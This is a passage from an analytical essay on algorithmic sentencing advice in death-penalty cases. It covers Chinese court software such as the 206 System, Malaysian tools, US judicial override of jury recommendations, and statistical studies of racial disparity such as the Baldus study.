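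A judge can follow the software without trusting it. In 2019, The Diplomat reported feedback from judges who found that the "similar" cases often weren't similar enough to be useful, and who thought experienced judges didn't need the system. Automation bias would be weak in a judge with that attitude, but a warning to the judge's superior would be just as effective. If Chinese judges do follow software closely, supervision is probably part of the reason, and training them to be more critical of machines would not change that.

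Whether alerts lead to more death sentences depends on which sentences the system treats as normal. Alerts will mainly flag lenient sentences if most past murder cases in the database ended in execution, and will mainly flag decisions to execute if most ended in a suspended sentence.

The alerts may also have less to correct than their supporters hope. 吴 (2021), in *量刑自由裁量权的边界*, analysed nearly 50,000 Beijing judgments for theft, fraud, robbery, intentional injury and traffic offences, and found that which judge heard the case explained 5% to 11% of the differences in sentences. Most judges stayed close to their colleagues' average, and only a few were far from it. 吴 proposes using algorithms to find and correct those few, especially the ones who stand out in several types of crime. Such a system would leave most judges alone in ordinary cases. Capital cases might be different, because an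 intermediate court hears few of them and one unusually severe judge could account for a large share of its death sentences.

Chinese scholars disagree about what this supervision does to judges. 贾 (2024), in *论数字法院*, favours continuous automated checks on the quality of judgments, along with risk warnings, and insists that the judge's central role must not change. 樊 (2025), in *被敞视的法官*, compares the judge to a prisoner in a panopticon, a prison built so that a guard can see every inmate at any time. 樊 writes that supervisors used to step in before or after a trial and can now watch each step as it happens. 樊 expects this to produce sentences that are uniform on the surface, partly because courts also assess judges' performance against the same standards.

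樊 has the better argument about incentives, because a judge's formal right to depart means less when every departure is reported to the person who assesses the judge. But a judge who once needed a superior's approval for every judgment and now has to explain only the unusual ones may have more freedom than before. A fair test of the alerts would compare them with the old system as well as with a judge who decides alone.

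### The 206 System and a murder trial in Shanghai

The best-documented use of court software in a Chinese capital case took place on 23 January 2019, when the Shanghai No. 2 Intermediate People's Court tried a robbery and murder case using the 206 System. Chinese law allows the death penalty for both crimes, and an intermediate court can impose it.

*China uses AI assistive tech on court trial for first time* (Jiang, 2019) reports that the system is named after 6 February 2017, the day a Communist Party commission told Shanghai to develop it. More than 400 people from the city's courts, prosecution offices and police worked on it with over 300 staff of iFlytek, a company known for speech recognition. Xinhua reported in *Shanghai improves legal practice with intelligent system* (2019) that the system had helped with more than 31,000 criminal cases in Shanghai by April 2019.

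In the murder trial, a judge, prosecutor or defence lawyer could ask aloud for a piece of evidence, and the system would show it on screens visible to everyone in the courtroom. Jiang gives the examples of surveillance video from the entrance to a building and the defendant's psychiatric report. The software also transcribed the hearing and identified who was speaking. According to Wu's *AI-aided justice* (2019), nobody filed paper documents during the trial.

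None of these accounts mentions the system proposing a sentence in that trial, and Jiang does not report the defendant's sentence. The accounts therefore document AI assisting in a trial that could have ended in a death sentence, but not recommending one.

According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, however, the system gives judges and prosecutors a prediction and a recommended sentence. The institute says it learns from past cases by extracting the punishment the law allows, the standard starting point, the sentence the court imposed and the circumstances the court considered.

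Its original purpose was to prevent wrongful convictions. The system contains guides to the evidence needed in 102 common types of case, and it checks that the file contains each required item and that the chain of evidence is logical. This could save lives without any advice about the sentence. If the system flags that only a confession links a suspect to a murder, the police may look for more evidence or a court may acquit. But the check does not show whether a confession is true. A file that passes may look more reliable than it is, and a judge who relies on the checklist may read the confession less carefully.

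Software for drug cases may be used in more capital cases than the Shanghai system is. Yunnan, a province on China's border with Myanmar and Laos, has a "Drug Case Big Data Analysis Platform". Guo and Yang list it among systems that typically offer similar cases and a reference sentence. Under Chinese law, anyone who traffics 50 grams or more of heroin can receive a death sentence, so many of the cases heard by Yunnan's intermediate courts are probably capital. A program can easily compare drug weights, but one that relied mainly on weight would match a poor courier carrying two kilograms for someone else with a dealer who owns two kilograms. A judge might want to sentence only the dealer to death, or neither of them. Guo and Yang do not say which facts the platform compares.

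These systems are least reliable in the hardest capital cases. 帅 (2020), in *人工智能辅助司法裁判的现实可能与必要限度*, reviewed programs including the 206 System and concluded that they are poor at recognising and reasoning about complex, unusual or publicly controversial cases. A murder case with disputed psychiatric evidence could easily be all three.

AI has since spread to much more of what judges do. Chen reported in *China’s court AI reaches every corner of justice system* that a director at the Supreme People's Court claimed the country's "smart court" system was connected to every working judge's desk and could change what it identified as human errors in a verdict. In one Jiangsu court, judges told Luo that a system that drafts whole judgments offered them "multiple-choice justice". Zheng (2026) reports in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* that Shenzhen's courts use a language-model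 system covering 85 procedures in civil, administrative and criminal cases, and that dozens of other cities are due to adopt it. Shenzhen's judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than the year before and about three per working day.

That pace leaves little time to check each draft against the case file. Most of those cases must be far simpler than a murder case, and judges presumably spend much longer on a capital trial. But a judge who approves several AI drafts a day may carry the habit of quick approval into a rare capital case, where it could lead to an execution.

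### Why judges accepted more AI-supported recommendations

Chinese prosecutors recommend a sentence to the court, and those in Shanghai can consult the 206 System first. Wu and Lin's *When Algorithms Meet Justice* uses data from the city's prosecution service and reports that judges accepted 75.8% of recommendations made with AI support and 65.6% of those made without it. Cases with AI support also took 23% less time.

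Automation bias is one possible explanation for a gap of about ten percentage points, but at least three others could each account for much of it.

The simplest explanation for a higher acceptance rate is that the software predicts judges' decisions well. It learned from past verdicts, so it should help prosecutors recommend the sentence the judge was going to impose anyway. Suppose a judge would give a thief three years, and a prosecutor without the software would ask for four and be rejected. With the software, the prosecutor asks for three and the judge accepts, so the acceptance rate rises but the thief still serves three years. Prosecutors have reason to want their recommendations accepted. In Jiangsu, according to Guo and Yang, a prosecution system scores the quality of each prosecutor's cases, and the scores can affect promotions.

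Prosecutors may also have used the software more in simple cases. Wu and Lin's summary does not explain how cases came to have AI support. Suppose judges accept 80% of recommendations in simple cases and 50% in complex ones, with or without AI. If 86% of the AI-supported cases were simple, judges would accept 75.8% of the recommendations in those cases. If 52% of the other cases were simple, they would accept 65.6%. These invented numbers reproduce the Shanghai figures exactly, even though the software in this example has no effect on judges.

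About 87% of Chinese criminal cases go through a procedure in which the defendant admits guilt in return for leniency. Since 2018, the law has directed courts to generally adopt the prosecutor's recommendation in these cases. Prosecutors sometimes show defendants the software's prediction during negotiations. Wu and Lin give the example of a prosecutor who says that the system predicts three to five years and offers to recommend the lower end in exchange for a guilty plea. If this persuades more defendants to plead guilty, courts will be expected to adopt the prosecutor's recommendation in more of the cases that involve the software.

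To detect automation bias, researchers would need cases in which the recommendation was wrong. For example, they could check whether judges accepted a recommendation that overlooked a payment to the victim more often when the software made the mistake than when a prosecutor made it unaided. Randomly assigning the software to prosecutors would make this comparison more reliable. The published acceptance rates also do not separate recommendations that were too harsh from those that were too lenient, so they cannot show whether AI support made sentences longer or shorter.

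Wu and Lin's fieldwork offers better evidence of influence, though on prosecutors rather than judges. They found that prosecutors who saw the system's recommendation first had great difficulty departing from it, even when the facts called for a different sentence. This is anchoring, perhaps with some automation bias. Wu and Lin do not report how much the system changed the prosecutors' recommendations, so the size of the effect is unknown.

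Software could therefore influence a death sentence before the case reaches a judge. If a program proposes death, the prosecutor may request it, and the judge may then treat the request as the starting point without knowing that it came from a program. If the judge also consults the 206 System, they receive the same recommendation from both the prosecutor and the software, and it looks like two opinions in agreement. Judging by Wu and Lin's examples, the prosecutors in the fieldwork dealt mostly with prison terms. They might be more reluctant to follow the program when it proposes death, because the decision is graver and more people examine the file.

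According to Wu and Lin, defence lawyers cannot use the system or challenge its algorithm, and often do not know that the prosecution consulted it. This makes it hard for them to catch its mistakes. In a capital case, the defence lawyer may be the only person who knows that a school once assessed the defendant as intellectually disabled. A lawyer who doesn't know that the program left this out can't tell the court why its recommendation is wrong.

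Official rules since 2022 keep the decision with the judge but do not specify whether a court must tell the parties that it used AI, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice.

### Malaysia

Malaysia's courts also have sentencing software. The country abolished mandatory death sentences in 2023, so its judges can now give murderers a long prison term instead.

In 2020, courts in Sabah and Sarawak, the two Malaysian states on Borneo, began using a program that recommends sentences for drug possession and rape. Neither offence, in the form that the program covered, carried the death penalty. Malaysia's capital drug offence is trafficking, which involves larger amounts. Even a reliable figure for how often judges followed the program would therefore measure only their willingness to accept advice about prison terms. They might follow advice about execution much less often,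 or much more often if they wanted to share the responsibility.

*法官與演算法* (何, 2025), a Taiwanese thesis, compares sentencing software in the United States, Malaysia and China. It concludes that the software can make sentences more consistent and courts more efficient, but may also reduce judges' discretion and independence. Malaysian judges gained discretion over death sentences only recently, so they have few habits of their own to weigh against a program's advice.

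If Malaysia extended the software to capital cases, the training data would largely determine the recommendations. The death penalty was mandatory for murder before the reform, so a program trained on murder judgments from that period would recommend death regardless of mitigating facts.

A program trained only on judgments since July 2023 would instead recommend prison in most cases, because the courts spared most of the death-row prisoners they resentenced. Two versions of the same software could therefore push judges toward opposite sentences, depending on whether the designers included cases from before 2023. Prisoners who had already spent years on death row also differ from newly convicted defendants, so the resentencing decisions would be an imperfect guide to new cases.

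### The figures nobody has published

The reports on the Zichuan program, the deviation alerts, the 206 System and the Malaysian software give figures for cases handled, time saved and recommendations accepted. None gives the number of death sentences with and without the software, so they do not show whether it changed that number.

In China, Shanghai began using the 206 System in 2017, some provinces started tests in 2018, and others adopted similar systems later. Researchers could compare each intermediate court before and after it adopted the software with courts that did not yet have it, which would separate the software's effect from changes in national policy. The Supreme People's Court wanted every court to be using AI by the end of 2025, so there may soon be no courts without it, but researchers could still use the older records.

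The study would need the number of capital cases in each court and year, and how many ended in immediate execution, a suspended death sentence or prison. It would also need the date when judges in capital cases, rather than the court as a whole, started to see the software's advice. The Supreme People's Court has reviewed every sentence of immediate execution since 2007, so it already has much of this data. The lower courts hold the files on cases in which a trial judge chose prison or a suspended sentence. Without those files, a researcher could not tell how many defendants the software had helped to spare.

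## Court records: jury recommendations that American judges could override

Alabama, Florida and Delaware have published the kind of records that China keeps secret. For decades, juries in these states recommended death or life imprisonment, and the trial judge could override them by imposing the other sentence. These recommendations are the best-documented example of capital sentencing advice that a judge could reject, although they came from people instead of software.

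### How override worked

After an Alabama jury convicted someone of capital murder, it heard further evidence and decided whether the aggravating circumstances outweighed the mitigating ones. The jury needed ten of its 12 votes to recommend death but only seven to recommend life without parole. The judge then weighed the same circumstances again, sometimes with evidence the jury had never heard. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in a dissent in *Woodward v. Alabama* (2013), notes that the judge had to consider the jury's recommendation but could reject it simply because he or she disagreed.

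The US Supreme Court upheld this system in 1995. It reasoned that since a state could let a judge impose death without any jury, the state could also let the judge decide how much weight to give a jury's recommendation. Alabama's Supreme Court later told judges to treat a recommendation of life as a mitigating factor and to explain in writing why they rejected it. Equal Justice Initiative's *The Death Penalty in Alabama* (2011), a report by a law firm that represents prisoners, found that judges had not treated the recommendation as mitigating in 57 of 98 cases. Many of those cases were older than the Alabama ruling, so the figure is weak evidence that judges disobeyed it.

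Florida had a much stricter test. From 1975, a judge could replace life with death only if the facts were so clear that "virtually no reasonable person could differ". Florida judges still did so 89 times in the 1980s, by Sotomayor's count, then 26 times in the 1990s and never after 1999. The Equal Justice Initiative credits the test with ending the practice. Given the delay, the test's wording probably mattered less than how strictly appeal courts enforced it.

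Until 1991, Delaware juries made the final decision on death sentences. That October, a jury could not agree on death for four men who had killed two armoured-car guards, so all four received life sentences. *The Death Penalty* (Hans, Blume and colleagues, 2015) describes how, within days, the legislature passed a bill that gave the decision to judges and made the jury's vote advisory. In the case of Sadiki Garden, whose jury had voted 9–3 for life, the state's Supreme Court later ruled that judges must give "great weight" to a recommendation of life. The legislature responded by letting judges decide how much consideration to give such a recommendation.

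Override ended soon after the US Supreme Court held in *Hurst v. Florida* (January 2016) that a jury must find every fact needed for a death sentence. Florida dropped override that year. Delaware's Supreme Court struck down the state's system and applied its decision to everyone on death row, according to *The Predictable Disarray* (Radelet and Cohen, 2017). Alabama's Supreme Court upheld override, but the legislature abolished it in April 2017 for future cases.

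### Which way judges used the power

| State | Years counted | Jury for life, judge imposed death | Jury for death, judge imposed life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama | 1976–2017 | about 102 | about 10 |
| Florida | 1972–2016 | 166 | at least 87 |
| Delaware | 1991–2007 | 1 | 17 |

The Alabama figures come from an online update of the Equal Justice Initiative's *The Death Penalty in Alabama*, which lists 112 overrides, 91% of them to impose a death sentence. Florida's 166 comes from Radelet and Cohen, and the 87 comes from the Equal Justice Initiative's 2011 report. The Delaware figures cover the 82 trials for which Hans and colleagues had the jury's vote.

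Judges in Alabama and Delaware had similar powers but used them in opposite directions. Part of the contrast comes from how each state counted votes. Delaware judges rejected 17 of 57 jury majorities for death (30%), but 14 of those 17 juries had voted 7–5, 8–4 or 9–3, which would not have counted as a recommendation of death in Alabama. Where at least ten jurors wanted death, Delaware judges rejected 3 of 29 recommendations, about 10%.

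Houston County's 27 death sentences made up 6% of Alabama's total, which implies about 450 death sentences in the state between 1977 and 2011. About 350 of them must have followed a jury's recommendation of death, and judges rejected only nine such recommendations, or about 2.5%. So Delaware's judges still seem to have been more willing than Alabama's to reject a jury's recommendation of death, though this comparison rests on three Delaware cases.

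Counts of overrides leave out the recommendations that judges accepted, including cases where a judge leaned towards death but followed the jury's recommendation of life. They show how often the advice failed to change a judge's mind, but the switching formula also requires the number of times it succeeded.

### Elections and the case for override

Mario Woodward shot and killed a police officer in Montgomery, Alabama. The jury voted 8–4 for life in prison, but the judge heard more evidence and sentenced him to death. The US Supreme Court declined to take the case, and Justice Sotomayor dissented from that refusal. Her dissent has no legal force, but it contains the best-known argument about why Alabama's overrides favored death. She saw no sign that Alabama's murders were worse than other states' or that its juries were more lenient. In her view, the only explanation supported by evidence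 was that judges who ran in partisan elections had given in to pressure from voters.

Sotomayor cites a regression by the lawyer Bryan Stevenson in which overrides were correlated with election years in most of the counties where they happened. The Equal Justice Initiative reports that overrides produced 30% of Alabama's new death sentences in 2008, an election year, and 7% in 1997, a non-election year.

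One judge told a newspaper that voters' reactions had "some impact, especially in high-profile cases". Ferrill McRae, a judge in Mobile, overrode six jury recommendations of life and none of death. His television advertisements named murderers he had sentenced to death, including one whose jury had voted for life.

The comparison of 2008 with 1997 is weak because it uses two selected years. Overrides produced half of all death sentences in both 1990 and 1991, though only 1990 was an election year. Alabama had about two overrides a year after 2000, so a single case could change the annual percentage a lot. Florida's record also counts against Sotomayor's explanation, because the state did not elect trial judges in partisan contests, yet in the 1980s its judges overrode life recommendations three times as often as Alabama's did. Elections probably explain only part of Alabama's record.

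If Sotomayor is right, pressure from voters led Alabama's judges to reject juries' advice to spare defendants' lives, just as it led the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study to follow advice to detain defendants. The same pressure would make a judge using sentencing software more likely to switch to a death sentence on its advice, and less likely to switch to a life sentence.

Defenders of override replied that sentencing is a judge's job. Andrew Brasher, then Alabama's solicitor general, argued that in other criminal cases the jury's verdict on guilt sets the range of possible sentences and the judge chooses within it, as Alabama Public Radio's *Lawyers for Alabama killer take aim at the abolished policy* (2026) recounts. Defenders also argued that judges have more experience. McRae said that Justice Thurgood Marshall had thought it better for someone who had seen more than one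 case to decide, according to Death Penalty News' *Alabama when judges override juries* (2011). Officials in Florida and Arizona had argued that judges were less easily swayed by emotion than juries and would impose fewer death sentences.

Brasher's argument supports letting judges choose the sentence, but it does not explain why they nearly always used override to impose death. The argument that judges have more experience is stronger, because jurors see one terrible crime and have nothing to compare it with. But a judge who corrects inexperienced juries should sometimes find them too harsh, and McRae never found one too harsh. Nearly half of the overrides towards death came from three of Alabama's 67 counties, so a defendant's sentence depended heavily on where the trial took place and who presided.

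Experience may also make judges more severe. Hans and colleagues found that Delaware judges were less likely to impose a death sentence in their first capital case than in later ones, after adjusting for other differences. The finding is tentative because there was hardly any gap before the adjustment.

### What happened when Delaware replaced juries with judges

Delaware moved capital sentencing decisions from juries to judges, which allowed a before-and-after comparison within one state. Hans and colleagues collected 146 capital cases that reached a sentencing hearing between 1977 and 2007, and coded more than 700 details of each from court files and other records. Under jury sentencing, 19% of the hearings ended in a death sentence. The figure rose to 53% under judges, then fell to 39% after 2002, when the state began requiring a jury to agree unanimously on at least one aggravating factor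 before the judge could consider death.

Hans and colleagues used logistic regression to check whether the cases had simply become worse. This method estimates how each factor changes the odds of a death sentence while holding the others constant. They included the number of aggravating and mitigating factors, the heinousness of the crime, whether the victim was a stranger, and the county. Having a judge decide multiplied the odds of a death sentence by about 22 outside Kent County, but by only about 1.3 in Kent County, where juries had been much more willing to impose death. The estimate of 22 is very imprecise because there were so few cases, and anything from about 3 to 150 would fit the data.

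Prosecutors also sought death more often, taking 12% of homicides to a capital sentencing hearing when juries decided and 25% in the first decade of judge sentencing. Judges were therefore probably not seeing worse crimes than juries had. The share of all homicides that ended in a death sentence rose from 2% to 13%, because there were twice as many hearings per homicide and each was nearly three times as likely to end in a death sentence. If prosecutors expected sentencing software to favour death, they might likewise seek it in more cases. A study of only the cases already before a judge would miss that part of the software's effect.

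The comparison also depends on the voting rule, because Delaware stopped requiring a unanimous jury when it gave judges the decision. In the 82 trials with recorded votes, 10 juries were unanimous for death, 57 had a majority for it, and judges imposed death 41 times. Judges therefore imposed about four times as many death sentences as a unanimity rule would have, but 28% fewer than a simple majority rule would have.

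Even the count of 10 may be misleading. Hans and colleagues cite interviews in which jurors with only advisory votes felt less responsible, and reported quicker and less thorough deliberations, than jurors with binding votes. If all 12 had needed to agree, some of the 11–1 juries might have argued longer and become unanimous.

The study also compares different decades, so other changes in Delaware between the 1980s and the 1990s could explain part of the rise. The court files sometimes lacked details of the mitigating evidence, especially when the defendant received a life sentence, and the database may have missed some life-sentence cases. The direction of the result is still convincing because it held after checks on crime rates, case selection and recorded differences between the cases.

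### A jury vote in 2000, an execution in 2026

Jeffery Lee shot and killed Jimmy Ellis and Elaine Thompson while robbing an Alabama pawnshop in December 1998. The jury voted 7–5 for life without parole, but in 2000 the judge sentenced him to death. Alabama executed Lee by lethal injection on 17 September 2026, three months after a court had blocked an execution by nitrogen gas, according to the Associated Press's *Alabama carries out execution of Jeffery Lee for 1998 double murder* (2026). Law360's *Ala. Executes Prisoner Who Challenged State's Methods* (2026) reports that the US Supreme Court had refused an emergency stay.

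By then, Alabama had been without override for nine years. Lee's lawyers argued that the state could not repeal the practice as wrong and still treat it as reliable enough to execute someone. *Fate of reported two dozen Alabama death row inmates appears in doubt* (Alabama Public Radio, 2026) reports that Governor Kay Ivey, who had signed the repeal, replied that the case showed why it did not cover existing sentences, because the victims had waited long enough. One of Lee's lawyers counted 27 people, including Lee, who still faced execution in June 2026 because of override (Giraldo, 2026, *A jury voted for Jeffery Lee to receive a life sentence*). A bill in the state legislature would give such prisoners a new sentencing.

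Lee was far from the first. Of the 53 people Alabama had executed between 1976 and July 2011, ten had been sentenced to death after their juries recommended life. If those recommendations had been binding, none of the ten would have been sentenced to death in those cases. If judges had decided without any jury, they might have imposed the same ten death sentences, and perhaps more.

If a court withdrew faulty sentencing software, the sentences the software had influenced would stand unless someone reopened them, as in Alabama. Florida, by contrast, granted 145 prisoners new sentencing hearings after *Hurst*. Of the 119 resentenced by January 2026, 78% received a sentence less than death, according to the Death Penalty Information Center. But Florida's Supreme Court excluded anyone whose sentence had become final before June 2002, and at least seven of the 19 people the state executed in 2025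 would otherwise have qualified.

### Florida's one-way rule

Florida judges can now override a jury's recommendation of death, but not a recommendation of life. Under the *2025 Florida Statutes* (Florida Senate, 2025), if fewer than eight of the 12 jurors vote for death, the jury must recommend life and the judge must impose it. If eight or more vote for death, the judge may impose either sentence.

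In 1972, the Florida Senate passed a bill that let judges override a jury's recommendation only from death to life, while the House wanted three judges to decide without a jury. According to Radelet and Cohen, a committee wrote a compromise on the last night of the session that allowed overrides in both directions. If the Senate's version had become law, none of the 166 overrides from life to death could have happened. In *Death-to-Life Overrides*, Radelet and Mello later argued for keeping only overrides from death to life, partly because this would reduce the state Supreme Court's workload.

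In Marcelle Waldon's case, the judge considered mitigating evidence that the jury never heard. Waldon had declined to present any to the jury, which voted 11–1 for death on each of two murders. The judge later received such evidence and weighed ten mitigating circumstances, including head injuries and childhood abuse, against five aggravating ones, according to *Polk County* by Tracking Florida's Death Penalty. The judge still imposed death, in January 2026, but could have spared Waldon because of the new evidence.

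In Florida, the judge's influence is strictly one-way, since the judge can only move the jury's answer towards life. The jury's recommendation can still push the judge towards death, because a judge who would otherwise have chosen life may follow eight jurors who want death. A program that could only push towards life would avoid this.

The rule also places an extra burden on judges who choose life. Under the Florida Senate's *CS for CS for SB 450* (2023), judges who don't accept the jury's recommendation must give written reasons, and they can reject only recommendations of death. This requirement resembles the Chinese deviation alerts, except that Florida judges never have to justify a sentence harsher than the jury recommended.

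A one-way rule also does not keep the total number of death sentences down if the state makes it easier for a jury to recommend death. Florida required a unanimous jury until April 2023, when it lowered the threshold to eight votes. In the resentencings that followed *Hurst*, the share ending in death rose from 17% to 33% after the change. Prosecutors chose which of these cases to pursue, so the new threshold may not explain the whole rise. But the Death Penalty Information Center gives the example of two men sentenced for the same crime. Alan Wade received life in 2022 because the jury was not unanimous, and Michael James Jackson received death in 2023 after an 8–4 vote.

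A one-way program could have the same weakness. If a legislature relaxed other protections because the software seemed like a safeguard, death sentences could rise even though the software never recommended one.

### How far a jury resembles a program

A jury has an authority that no program has, because its twelve citizens speak for the community. Sotomayor objected to a system in which one judge could displace them. Alabama's judges overrode juries' recommendations of life about 100 times despite that authority, so a program that recommended life would probably not restrain a judge under the same pressure. A program that recommended death might have more influence, because the judge could cite it as a seemingly neutral source.

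Judges might also respect software more than they respect jurors. In Woodward's case, the judge suspected that some jurors had found the task daunting and yielded to the defence's emotional appeal. A judge could not make that criticism of a program. The argument for trusting judges over jurors because they have seen more than one case would favour a program trained on thousands of cases even more.

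A judge who has sat through a whole trial usually has an opinion before the jury votes. Software can propose a sentence before the judge opens the file, so its advice can anchor the judge's decision more strongly than a jury's recommendation.

Delaware's judges were more likely to impose death when more jurors voted for it. They did so in all ten cases with a unanimous vote for death, in 16 of 19 with a 10–2 or 11–1 vote, and in 14 of 28 with a narrower majority. The juries may not have influenced the judges, since both heard the same evidence. A judge might treat a program's confidence score like a jury's vote, even though a score of 60% does not mean that four or five people heard the witnesses and were unconvinced.

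Jurors who recommend life may know something that a program would miss. *Rejecting the Jury* (Radelet, 1985) examined 326 Florida death sentences, 84 of which judges imposed by overriding a jury's recommendation of life. Those 84 cases did not differ significantly from the rest on 11 recorded characteristics, such as the defendant's age and the victim's sex. Software that used only those characteristics would have struggled to identify the defendants whom juries wanted to spare.

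Lingering doubt about guilt is one reason jurors vote for life. Chamblee and Mulvaney (2016) point out that overrides account for less than a quarter of Alabama's death sentences but half of its death-row exonerations. That half is only three of six exonerations, and chance alone would produce a share that high about one time in eight. But one of the three was Walter McMillian, whose jury voted for life after several witnesses had placed him at a church fish fry at the time of the murder. The judge sentenced him to death, and he spent six years on death row before his lawyers proved that the prosecution's witnesses had lied. A sentencing program that took the guilty verdict as fact could not have accounted for the jury's doubt.

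## Statistical models trained on past capital cases

The designers of a program trained on past capital cases must choose which outcome it is trained to predict. In Alabama, they could choose the jury's recommendation or the judge's final sentence, which conflict in the roughly 100 cases where judges imposed death after the jury recommended life. If they chose the judges' sentences, Walter McMillian's death sentence would count as a correct answer in the training data.

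Researchers have been fitting statistical models to capital cases since at least the 1980s, to test or criticise the system. None of the models described here advised a trial judge, but they give a fairly good idea of what sentencing software would learn from the same records.

### Predicting which prisoners a state will execute

Karamouzis and Harper (2008), in *An artificial intelligence system suggests arbitrariness of death penalty*, trained a neural network on federal records of death-row prisoners from 1973 to 2000. A neural network is a program that turns inputs into an answer by means of adjustable weights. The inputs here were facts such as a prisoner's sex, race, age, schooling, state, earlier convictions and type of capital offence, and the answer was whether the state had executed the prisoner. After each wrong answer, the training procedure moved the weights towards the right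 one. Training used 1,000 prisoners. The network then classified 300 others and got 276 right, or 92%, according to Scientific American's *Who Will Die?*

Everyone in the data already had a death sentence, so the network could not learn what distinguishes defendants sentenced to death from those sentenced to life, and it could not help a judge choose between the two sentences. It predicted what appeal courts and governors would do years after the trial.

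The 92% figure is impressive only if guessing with no information would score much lower. *Archive for May, 2005* (2005), from the legal blog Overlawyered, objected, in response to an early report of the project, that a model with no variables could be right more than 80% of the time, presumably by always answering "not executed". That objection probably doesn't apply to the researchers' own sample. Half of the 1,000 training cases involved executed prisoners, according to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Education and the Fairness of Capital Punishment*, and if the 300 test cases had the same mix, always giving the same answer would score only 50%.

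The objection is much stronger on a real death row. If states eventually execute one in ten of the people they condemn, and the network is right 92% of the time about both those who are executed and those who are not, then out of 1,000 prisoners it would correctly pick 92 of the 100 who are executed and wrongly pick 72 of the other 900. Only 56% of its predictions of execution would be correct. Its overall accuracy would still be 92%, but predicting "not executed" for everyone would be 90% accurate. A court that buys sentencing software should therefore ask what mix of cases produced the advertised accuracy.

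Some of the 300 cases may also have been easy to classify. The inputs included the year each person was convicted, and appeals take so long that few people condemned in 1998 could have been executed by 2000. If the comparison group included prisoners still on death row, the network could have classified many of them from the year of conviction alone.

The researchers later removed one input at a time to see which mattered most. Schooling mattered most, sex a good deal and race little. The Oxford Uehiro Centre suggests that better-educated prisoners cope better with appeals, but notes that it found these results only in a news story. Removing an input also barely changes the accuracy when another input carries much the same information, so race could look unimportant simply because it overlaps with state or schooling.

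Richard Dieter, who then directed the Death Penalty Information Center, told Scientific American that the best predictor was the state of conviction. Texas carried out 26 of the country's 42 executions in 2007.

### Does accurate prediction mean that executions are arbitrary?

Harper, a criminologist, argued that if "this mindless software" could predict who would die, then "there's some arbitrariness here", as Leach reports in *Using software to model death row outcomes*.

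Taken literally, the argument is backwards, because no program could predict the result if states picked prisoners by lottery. *Can neural networks predict the death penalty?*, a critique by a machine-learning specialist, makes this point and says that high accuracy from irrelevant facts would instead be a sign of bias. Harper probably used "arbitrary" loosely, to mean depending on things that should not matter.

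Even in that sense, the argument works only if the inputs are irrelevant, but the type of offence and earlier convictions are relevant. Irrelevant facts can also stand in for relevant ones. Will Dwinnell, a reader who commented on the critique, gives an invented example in which 28% of the condemned men had killed a police officer but only 4% of the women had. A network with no record of the victim's job could use the prisoner's sex as a substitute. Dwinnell suggests first building a model from legitimate facts, then measuring how much adding the irrelevant ones improves it.

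### The Baldus study

A team of researchers had already done something close to this in Georgia. David Baldus, Charles Pulaski and George Woodworth collected data on more than 2,000 murder cases from the 1970s. Warren McCleskey, a black man condemned for killing a white police officer during a shop robbery, relied on their study to challenge his sentence. The U.S. Supreme Court's *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987) gives these figures:

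| Defendant and victim | Prosecutor sought death | Court imposed death |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendant, white victim | 70% | 22% |
| White defendant, white victim | 32% | 8% |
| White defendant, black victim | 19% | 3% |
| Black defendant, black victim | 15% | 1% |

Georgia courts sentenced 4% of black defendants and 7% of white defendants to death. The rate was probably lower for black defendants because most of them had killed black victims, and those cases rarely ended in a death sentence. An audit of sentencing software that compared only defendants' races could suggest leniency towards black defendants and would miss the largest disparity in Georgia, which was by the victim's race.

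To check whether the murders of white victims were worse, Baldus used logistic regression, as Hans and colleagues later did in Delaware. The method gives every recorded fact, including the victim's race, its own weight. It adds up the weights of the facts present in a case to get a total, s, and converts s into the probability of a death sentence with the formula p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A computer picks the weights that best fit the sentences courts imposed.

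With 39 nonracial facts in the model, the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was white and 1.1 times as high when the defendant was black. The Court described the first result as "4.3 times as likely", but odds are different from chances. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, and multiplying those odds by 4.3 gives a chance of about 32%, not the 43% implied by the Court's wording.

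Baldus testified that the effect of race disappeared in the most aggravated murders and was strongest in moderately aggravated ones, where prosecutors and juries had a real choice. In those cases, 34.4% of killers of white victims were sentenced to death, compared with 14.4% of killers of black victims. Software advice is also most likely to change the sentence in these cases, so a model that had learned the racial pattern would do the most harm there.

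### Why the Supreme Court rejected McCleskey's claim

The federal trial court found the study's data incomplete and its models unstable. Adding 20 variables to the largest model sharply reduced the statistical significance of race. The court also objected that this model's r² was below 0.5, which it took to mean that the model failed to predict half of the cases. This misreads r², which measures how much of the variation in outcomes a model accounts for, not how many cases it predicts correctly.

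The Supreme Court assumed that the study was statistically valid but ruled against McCleskey, five votes to four. Under the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, he had to prove that someone in his own case had discriminated on purpose, which averages across hundreds of juries could not do. The majority also held that the study did not show a risk of prejudice high enough to violate the ban on cruel and unusual punishments. It feared that accepting the claim would open every other kind of sentence to the same challenge, and said that such arguments should be made to legislatures.

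The majority reasoned that averages from past cases cannot show why a particular defendant was sentenced to death. If so, they also seem a poor basis for software to recommend death for the next defendant. The Court also confirmed that a state must let a jury or judge consider any relevant fact that might lead them to spare the defendant, including facts that a program does not record.

### How a model can repeat the pattern without race

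Deleting race from the data can fail to solve the problem, as an invented example illustrates. Suppose there were 100 mid-range murders with white victims and 100 with black victims, all equally serious in every way the law recognises. Courts imposed death in 34 of the white-victim cases and 14 of the black-victim cases, close to the Georgia rates. Of the white victims, 80 lived in the north of a city and 20 in the south. Of the black victims, 20 lived in the north and 80 in the south.

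A model that uses neighbourhood but not race as an input will calculate that 30% of northern cases and 18% of southern cases ended in a death sentence. If the program shows judges these percentages as scores, the average score is about 28% for cases with white victims and 20% for cases with black victims. This shrinks the original gap of 20 percentage points to about 7, but every further input related to race could restore more of it.

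If the program instead recommends death for the higher-scoring half of the cases, it will recommend death in 80 of the cases with white victims and 20 of those with black victims. The gap is then 60 points, three times the gap when courts decided without the program. In real data, legally relevant facts would also affect the scores, so the result would be less extreme, but turning a probability into a yes-or-no recommendation can still make an old disparity worse.

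Keeping race in the data while fitting the model works better. Baldus later did this in New Jersey to ensure that legitimate facts were not "carrying any possible race effects", according to the New Jersey Supreme Court's *In re: Proportionality Review Project (II)* (2000). In the example, a model that includes the victim's race will show that the neighbourhood makes no difference. The designers can then calculate each score as if race were the same in every case, which gives 24% for all 200.

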